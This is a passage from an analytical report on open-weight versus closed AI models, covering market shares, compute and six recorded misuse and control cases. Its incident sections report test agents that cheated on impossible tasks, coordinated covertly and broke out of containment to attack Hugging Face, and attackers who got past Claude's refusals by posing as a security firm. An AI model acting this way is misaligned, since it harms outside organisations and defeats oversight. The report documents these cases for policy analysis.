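Open-weight releases ended several of these delays, and the strongest recent ones have come from China. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight systems (*Red Lines*, 2026). Since DeepSeek R1, observers have speculated that Beijing would eventually force its developers to close their models. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) noted in August that the open releases had continued.

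There are now several signs that this may change. In April the newsletter ChinaTalk reported that some Chinese laboratories had begun keeping their newest weights private, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. ChinaTalk concluded that the laboratories could not afford to keep giving away models that cost so much to train. In July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). In October Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS described in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

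Beijing also has reasons to stay open. The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank, explains that China can't accumulate chips the way the United States does, so it publishes models and lets developers around the world improve them. Open weights also help Chinese chips compete with Nvidia's. In the same month as the ministry's talks, the chair of the World AI Conference in Shanghai endorsed responsible international open-source work in a statement, as Commey notes. The Strategist expects a mixture of open and closed models. The draft controls did not immediately stop releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

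A government order could close every developer's models together, whereas companies deciding for commercial reasons might not all close theirs. If seven developers decided independently and each had an 80 per cent chance of closing its models, all seven would do so only about 21 per cent of the time. A single developer that stayed open could go on supplying everyone else.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing and American developers continued as before, the lag might grow from about two months to nearly six, judging by Raschka's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. That would be long enough to ship and install a patch, based on Landolt and colleagues' timings.

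But the models already published would stay in circulation, and China's own agencies would presumably still have access to the new ones.

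## Who gains: data on use, ownership and market share

Access policies mostly affect who has a model for its first few months. Over several years, who gains from AI depends on who can train the strongest models, who has enough chips to run models on a huge scale, and who can use them. A few companies can dominate training while almost anyone can use the results, so no single figure can describe how concentrated AI is.

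### Who can train a frontier model

Training the strongest models takes enormous computing power. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common data-centre chip) that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

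| | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were running worldwide if chips take three months to install after sale, which would give the five about 38 per cent. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five had about half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image generators and social media recommendation systems.

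OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to take a larger share. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if the two companies started with 20 per cent between them and kept up that pace:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

They would have about 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and it could not keep rising fast enough for this projection to hold unless AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

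These figures describe the competition to build the newest models. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of GPT-4-scale models at once, so a few per cent of those chips would be enough to train one. Many large companies and governments could probably afford that. Such a model is capable enough for the automated spying that Schneier warned about, so a state can train one for that purpose even if it is far behind the frontier.

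### Who owns the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, and that their share had fallen.

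The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024. That is about half a per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so even several times as many would not change China's share of the world total much.

Chips still matter when anyone can download a model. If each of the 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3 had the power of an H100, Google's 5 million would be enough to run about 78,000 copies, while a group of hospitals that rented 64 could run one. One copy is enough to summarise a patient's notes, but reading a whole country's email takes a great many chips.

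People without chips can pay a host to run an open-weight model for them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured these services in late 2025 and found that many hosts offered the same models at fairly similar listed prices, but differed in speed, compatibility and the length of text they accepted. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

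When customers switch from a closed model to an open one, much of their money moves from the model's developer to whoever owns the chips. Nvidia and Microsoft led the open letter against restrictions, and both had a commercial reason to do so, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents them out.

### Who uses which models

The most detailed public figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the top nine models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion. A year earlier, OpenRouter handled 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one of the top nine models was Chinese.

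USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, points out that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. The Chinese total is therefore a rough guide to the use of open-weight models. But the comparison with American models covers only the top nine models. Lower-ranked models processed another 80 trillion tokens, 38 per cent of the total. Use of the Chinese models was also concentrated, with a single DeepSeek model processing 31 per cent of all the platform's tokens.

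Measured by spending, however, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads the largest category on OpenRouter, which is writing software to a given plan. It took 22 per cent of that spending, against 10.1 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro in second place, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on a Chinese state website that had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. *State of AI* (2026), based on earlier data covering 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, similarly found that customers used closed models for valuable work and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work.

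Revenue is far more concentrated than use. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion in January. That was a little over half of the generative AI industry's revenue. Every other company devoted to developing models, including the Chinese laboratories, earned less than $1 billion a year at last count. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*, the two companies took about 89 per cent of sales among 34 leading AI start-ups, 4.5 percentage points more than six months before.

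OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimated that it carried about 2 per cent of the world's tokens in spring 2026, when Google alone processed 32 times as many. OpenRouter's traffic has grown about ninefold since May, so its share may now be higher. Its customers are disproportionately software developers, and its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that run DeepSeek on their own machines.

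The platform's rankings also group models by where their developers are based, which doesn't indicate where the users live. Borri and colleagues provide indirect evidence of which countries' businesses gain. They compared companies whose share prices moved most closely with growth in AI use against those whose prices did so least. In the American market, shares in the first group returned about 0.6 percentage points more a week. The difference was 0.1 points in other developed markets, and in emerging markets, including China, it was too small to distinguish from chance. These are investors' returns over little more than two years, so they are weak evidence about how many people in each country use AI or benefit from it.

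### Chinese models inside American companies

The joint report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who examined three companies, shows how much use these counts can miss. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

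Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb's assistant handles about 29 million exchanges a year that don't appear in any Chinese company's sales, and OpenRouter does not count requests to a company's own copy of a model. The third company, Anysphere, built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

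The chairs found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed. Over the preceding year, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the main website for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because a single copy may serve millions of people or none.

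The chairs fear a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap telephone equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairs also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

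Their 12 recommendations include:

- an American programme to develop open-weight models
- an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, with a standard for tracing where they came from
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models.

The report also calls for sharing information about threats, penalties for illicit distillation, and rules agreed with allies.

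The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash said that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Nobody could replace equipment on thousands of phone masts that quickly. The chairs' claim that models are harder to trace is more convincing, and Composer 2 is a good example. But they presented the three companies as illustrations, so we can't tell from their report how common such cases are.

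The proposed American programme would reduce dependence on China, but it would not restore anyone's control over misuse, because a criminal could download an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one and train away its refusals just as cheaply.

### What open weights have changed

Supporters of open weights say that publishing models spreads power. The clearest change is that users of an open model can choose among hosts or run it themselves, whereas only the developer of a closed model can decide who offers it. This makes users less dependent on the developer. For example, if Alibaba stopped publishing models, Airbnb could keep using the ones it has. The committees also accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

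Open-weight models are also often cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared models' error rates on a hard science test with the cost of running them on it. Open models gave the best results at low and middle prices, while closed models mostly had the lowest error rates. In AISI's tests of hacking skill, open models were cheaper than the closed models they matched.

It is much harder to say how much of this is due to openness. *The Price of Progress* suggests that competition caused one large fall in prices, but several other things changed at the same time. AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, which by itself cuts the annual cost of the same work by about 23 per cent. The House chairs say that leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses and rely on state investment and subsidised computing power, which could make a closed model cheap too. Closed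 developers also sell cheap models. In the data behind *State of AI*, Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open DeepSeek V3 both cost less than $0.40 per million tokens.

The ability to build frontier models has spread much less. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that open weights could be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", though he also says that people who have a model's weights can only use it, not improve on it. A company can, however, make an open model better at a particular kind of work, as Anysphere did when it trained Moonshot's model into its own flagship product. But to start from a much stronger model, Anysphere would have to wait for another developer to publish one or pay for a far larger training run itself.

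The figures on chips support Alexander. From early 2024 to the end of 2025, open models came close to the best closed ones, and the five largest owners' share of computing power rose by eight percentage points. Publishing weights did not prevent that increase, though it probably didn't cause it, since demand for every kind of AI was growing and the richest companies could buy the most chips.

Chinese developers are a partial exception. They have about a twentieth of the world's AI chips, yet several companies have trained models only a few months behind the leaders. Smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation may explain some of this, but a company's share of the world's chips clearly exaggerates how far ahead its models are. These developers still had to train large models themselves. An ordinary business that downloads the weights no longer depends on a supplier, but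 it doesn't gain the means to become a supplier itself.

### Whether closed developers check one another

Critics of closed models fear that a few companies will accumulate too much power, but competition among those companies should limit it. Anthropic's share of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from about 15 per cent at the start of 2025 to about 60 per cent by August 2026. These figures somewhat overstate the change, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. Even so, OpenAI led the market in early 2025 and lost that lead within about 18 months.

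Competition also brings new abilities to customers sooner. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since coding agents took off in 2025, compared with every 120 days in the previous period and every 213 days before that. Customers can also switch easily. On OpenRouter, 70 per cent of accounts use models from at least two providers, though people who sign up for a service offering hundreds of models are more likely than most to try several.

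This competition protects customers from high prices and from one company's refusal to serve them. It does less to protect the people whose messages those customers analyse. A landlord who wants a model to search tenants' social media accounts can more easily find a willing supplier when five are competing.

The competitors also depend on one another. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and from Google, whose models compete with its own, and has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for more. Such contracts may give both sides a reason to treat each other well, but they also mean a few data-centre owners could damage several developers at once. A new closed developer would have to rent from many of the same companies. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year.

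### Market share and political power

None of these figures directly measures power over other people. A security agency that spent $10 million on AI to read intercepted messages would account for about 0.01 per cent of what customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI in a year. A model that a government trained in secret would have no market share. Usage counts are no better at revealing such cases. IANS reports that a Chinese military project sought models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet, where outside platforms could not record requests. Large American companies were using some of the same model families.

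A large market share doesn't guarantee political power either. Anthropic was probably earning more than any other dedicated AI developer when the export-control order of June 2026 led it to switch off two models. Its customers could turn to OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, but those companies are American too, so switching would help little if the US government gave them all the same order. The models that companies like Airbnb run on their own servers would be much harder to shut off.

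## Recorded cases under closed and open control

Six recent cases give more direct evidence than benchmarks and market shares of what happens when someone misuses a powerful model or its developer loses control of it. The table lists who controlled the model in each case and what went wrong.

| Case | Who controlled the model | What failed or came under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, which was testing its own models | Containment and monitoring inside the laboratory |
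| Espionage through Claude, autumn 2025 | Anthropic, which hosted it for customers | Refusals and checks on accounts |
| PHP2Shell flaws, October 2026 | OpenAI and Google, whose models helped to find them | Secrecy until the repairs were ready |
| Weaknesses in deployed cryptography, December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, which had not released the models | Some of the mathematics behind encryption, and public checking of it |
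| Dispute over domestic surveillance, 2026 | Anthropic, with the US Defense Department as its customer | A supplier's limits on what a government may do |
| Users' conversations and unpublished research, 2025–26 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Users' control over what they had typed |

Closed models are central to all six, partly because of how such cases come to light.

### A break-in by a developer's own agents

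OpenAI tests how well its models can hack by having them attack programs inside an isolated environment. In July 2026, it launched tens of thousands of agents on one such test. It had reduced their refusals and switched off its usual filters to find out the most they could do. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

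Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was marked.

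OpenAI had as much control as a developer can have, and no outsider had access to the model that did most of the damage. But its containment failed when the agents found an unknown flaw in the software store and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI had earlier warnings, because agents had used the store to communicate in May and caused an outage there in early July, according to its technical report on the incident. The filters on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, so OpenAI was monitoring its customers more closely than its own experiment. In August, it admitted that it could have reacted sooner, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

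Open weights would not have made such a break-in less likely, because anyone could have run the same model without filters on a machine connected to the internet, though few people could have afforded to run tens of thousands of agents. Closed weights also let OpenAI deactivate its research model after the break-in, encrypt it and bar researchers from using it.

Hugging Face benefited from having a private copy of GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to process the attacker's commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had noticed the intrusion, and that with GLM-5.2 the security team did in hours what would usually take days. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) called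 the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Earlier access might have given the team a hosted model that cooperated, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the attacker's commands and the stolen passwords to a provider. If it had chosen OpenAI, Hugging Face would have unknowingly sent them to the company whose agents were attacking it.

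The damage was fairly small. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intruders reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or applications. The intruders were agents trying to pass a test, and a criminal with the same access would probably have wanted more.

### Spies who used a hosted service

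In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign.

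The group got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm running a legitimate test and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, closed the accounts it found and notified targeted organisations. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which accidentally hindered the attackers.

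Ars Technica reported that outside researchers doubted how independently Claude had acted. Anthropic had published few technical details for them to check, and the story suited a company that wanted to appear both powerful and vigilant. The doubts are more about Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work than about whether the campaign took place.

Closed control did not prevent these attacks, but it probably shortened them. If the group had run a model privately, Anthropic could not have seen its requests or closed its accounts. The group used Anthropic's service even though Anthropic could monitor it, which suggests that the group had no equally good model to run privately. That fits AISI's estimate that open models were six to ten months behind on cyber skill for most of 2025.

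By the summer of 2026 this reason for using a hosted service was much weaker. On AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly after it reported the campaign. So about nine months after Anthropic caught the group, a state agency could probably have run similar attacks on its own computers, where no provider could catch it by monitoring a hosted service.

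### PHP2Shell and the question of open models

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. According to The Next Web, security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

Someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the maintainers privately, and everyone keeps it secret until a fix is ready. Word of the PHP2Shell flaw leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit it before it was fixed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation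 confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale exploitation.

Closing every model's weights would not have stopped the discovery, which came through closed models. It might have helped after the leak, because an attacker could give the published repair to a private copy of an open model and ask for a working attack. The Firefox experiment used the same method with hosted GLM-5.3. The success against the decoys shows that someone could build a working attack within days. We can't tell whether the lack of widespread attacks was due to quick repairs, sites going partly offline, or attackers being slower than people feared.

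People began to call the month "Black October" because so many serious flaws were disclosed, including PHP2Shell. PHP2Shell led the researcher Nathan Lambert to reconsider an argument from a few weeks earlier. Lambert had claimed that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Break-ins would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. GLM-5.3, an open model, had since reached a similar level, and little seemed to have changed.

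In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this on 30 October but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains its software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. Lambert also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not collapse.

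Lambert is right that some predictions were too pessimistic. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Two months after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, no publicly known event fitted that description. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

The comparison with April is less convincing. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Mozilla and other partners in Project Glasswing had spent about five months repairing flaws Mythos Preview had found. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, criminals would have had the model before that work began. The defenders' head start, which a leak would have removed, may partly explain why autumn was fairly quiet. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unpatched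 in November.

Lambert also mentions the theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month. It is poor evidence about open weights. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI.

Better evidence came in late November from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations that have been attacked. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The attackers combined ready-made hacking frameworks, built for testing defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission.

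These attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later versions may not be. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. An NCSC official expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

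This looks much more like Lambert's acceleration than Wiblin's disaster. Open models also seem to have started adding to the harm. The rise began around the time Zhipu published GLM-5.3, but the timing proves little because the frameworks were spreading too. If nobody published weights, some of these attackers would turn to the resellers, but providers can look for resellers' accounts and close them. Attacks would continue, but they would be harder to sustain.

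### Why the public record is lopsided

A provider that catches someone misusing a hosted model can publish a report, as Anthropic did about the espionage. When the model runs on a private machine, only the victim can report the attack, and victims rarely know which model the attacker used.

Hugging Face had a full log of its attacker's actions but could not tell whether a hosted model or an open one had carried them out. It found out only because OpenAI traced the activity to its own test. If the attacker had been a stranger using a downloaded model, the AI might never have been identified.

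Suppose, with made-up numbers, that attackers carry out 1,000 attacks with hosted models and 1,000 with private copies of open models. Providers notice 30 per cent of the hosted attacks and publish one in five of those, which makes 60 reports. Investigators working for the victims identify the model in 1 per cent of all attacks, which adds about 10 cases to each group. The public then hears of about 70 attacks with hosted models and 10 with open ones, although the true numbers are equal.

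The lack of known attacks using GLM-5.3 is therefore weaker evidence than the same lack would be for Claude, but it is still evidence. An attack that shut down hospitals across a country would be noticed whichever model was used, so the record is more reliable for disasters than for ordinary crime.

A second bias works in the opposite direction, because a company can keep quiet about its failures or never look for them. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its existing records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. It found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed at the time, according to GovTech's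 *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. By Anthropic's account, the review began on 23 July and had identified all three cases by the next day.

California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also alleges OpenAI refused to give it details of all the incidents. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI says it is working on the problem and that the case targets something that "every major AI lab" faces.

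Even METR's independent investigation depended on the developer, OpenAI, which decided which dates METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from its report. METR states that, apart from any removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Because the transcripts were so long, METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

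Counting published incidents can't settle the argument about open and closed models. Reports from organisations that help victims, such as the NCSC, are a better guide because they don't depend on providers disclosing misuse, but they are vague about which models the attackers used.

### A weakness known to two companies and a few governments

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods, so the public doesn't know exactly what the models found. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards,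 designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

The discovery has some outside confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

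Keeping the models closed probably made a large difference. If either company had published its weights without running these tests, thieves or a hostile intelligence service might have found the weaknesses first. Instead, the government got a warning, and both companies began replacing their own encryption, which they intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

That advantage may be brief, because a person who understands a mathematical weakness may be able to exploit it without the model that found it. A few leaked pages could be enough, and nobody could withdraw them. Two companies also reached their findings separately within a few months, which suggests that a third with similar models could do the same. The joint statement makes the same point when it says that "American labs are not the only research labs".

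Some of the harm may also be irreversible. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a 2 December warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive US networks, that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. New encryption protects only the messages people send after they install it. If a medical record is already in a foreign archive, withholding the method of breaking its encryption only delays when somebody can read it.

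Secrecy also gives an advantage to those who know the secret. The NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. If the weakness is practical to exploit, the agency could read messages that their senders think are safe, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. Publishing the details would remove the advantage but expose everyone who had not yet updated.

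Cryptographers usually trust an algorithm because many people have attacked it in public and failed. Anthropic followed that custom in July with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks that Mythos Preview helped to find on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI had become good at code-breaking at about the best possible time, because the world was already changing its algorithms.

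The December findings affect algorithms in use, so the companies did not make them public, and confusion followed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a week of increasingly dire speculation about banks and large parts of the internet. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that the findings affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key cryptography. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. A hospital's computer staff had no way to judge between these accounts and could only take the advice on trust.

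### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Encryption does not protect information that a government can buy or already holds. Such information was central to Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026. The department was using Claude on its classified networks under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but it wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

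Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that US law lets the government buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically assemble them into pictures of the lives of very large numbers of people. The department answered that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. It also said that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces used a product.

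The department's promise not to break the law did not fully address Amodei's worry, which was about what the law permits. Combining purchased records is a clear example of practical obscurity failing, because the records had always been for sale.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

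The department found other suppliers almost immediately. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted its terms, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the president's order. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. After critics found the wording too loose, it added that the department would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

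Criminals who wanted Mythos Preview's abilities on a private machine had to wait about five months for a substitute, while the Defense Department waited less than a day. A single company's refusal therefore did very little to keep the capability from a rich and legitimate buyer. It may have affected the terms, since OpenAI tightened its contract after the dispute drew public attention to the subject.

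If every closed developer had refused, the department would have had a harder time, but it could have used open-weight models, which are good enough to sort messages or purchased records. The availability of these models would have made Anthropic's refusal even less effective. Citizens would not have gained a comparable ability from them, because they don't have the records.

The law is the remaining safeguard, but Schneier is pessimistic about it. Governments could prohibit mass spying, but he points out that the United States has done nothing to limit mass surveillance, and he sees no reason why spying should be different. Violations would also be hard to detect. A landlord who misuses a hosted model leaves a record with the provider, but a classified network is designed to keep outsiders from seeing how people use it.

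### What providers keep about their users

Courts can also demand records that providers keep. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The order applied to the free and ordinary paid versions and stayed in force until late September.

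In January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the opposing side in a lawsuit 20 million user conversations with identifying details removed. The users had done nothing wrong and had no part in the case. The court limited who could see the conversations, but removing identifying details gives only modest protection now that models can identify many people from what they write.

The court's order could not cover people who ran an open-weight model at home, because no company held their conversations. People who used the same kind of model through a hosting company lacked that protection, since a court can just as easily order a host to keep logs. The order also did not affect some of OpenAI's business customers, because their contracts already provided that OpenAI would store nothing. Exposure therefore depended on where the model ran and what its operator stored, and a closed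 service can choose to store nothing.

The commercial incentive to read private messages may become a bigger problem than court orders. Google once used the text of Gmail messages to choose advertisements but later stopped. Schneier thinks it almost certainly stopped because advertisers learned too little from keywords, and he expects companies to resume the practice when AI can understand what people are writing about.

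Scientists also fear that unpublished work they type into an AI tool will help the company that runs it. Two disputes in the autumn of 2026 raised this possibility. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than the company suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

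The other dispute concerns OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published the solution on 8 September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool. Live Science reported that OpenAI denies having seen the work and says Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

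Similar results do not prove that anyone copied. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI say their own researchers did in cryptography, and rival groups tend to choose the same promising problems. But outsiders can't check a company's denial, because the company holds the logs and knows what went into its training data, while the scientist has only a record of what they typed.

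A research group could avoid this doubt by running an open-weight model privately, though it would usually have to accept a weaker model. Doing so would not have settled Buckmaster's complaint, because a company can also hear about unpublished work from people who know of it.

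## What follows for governance

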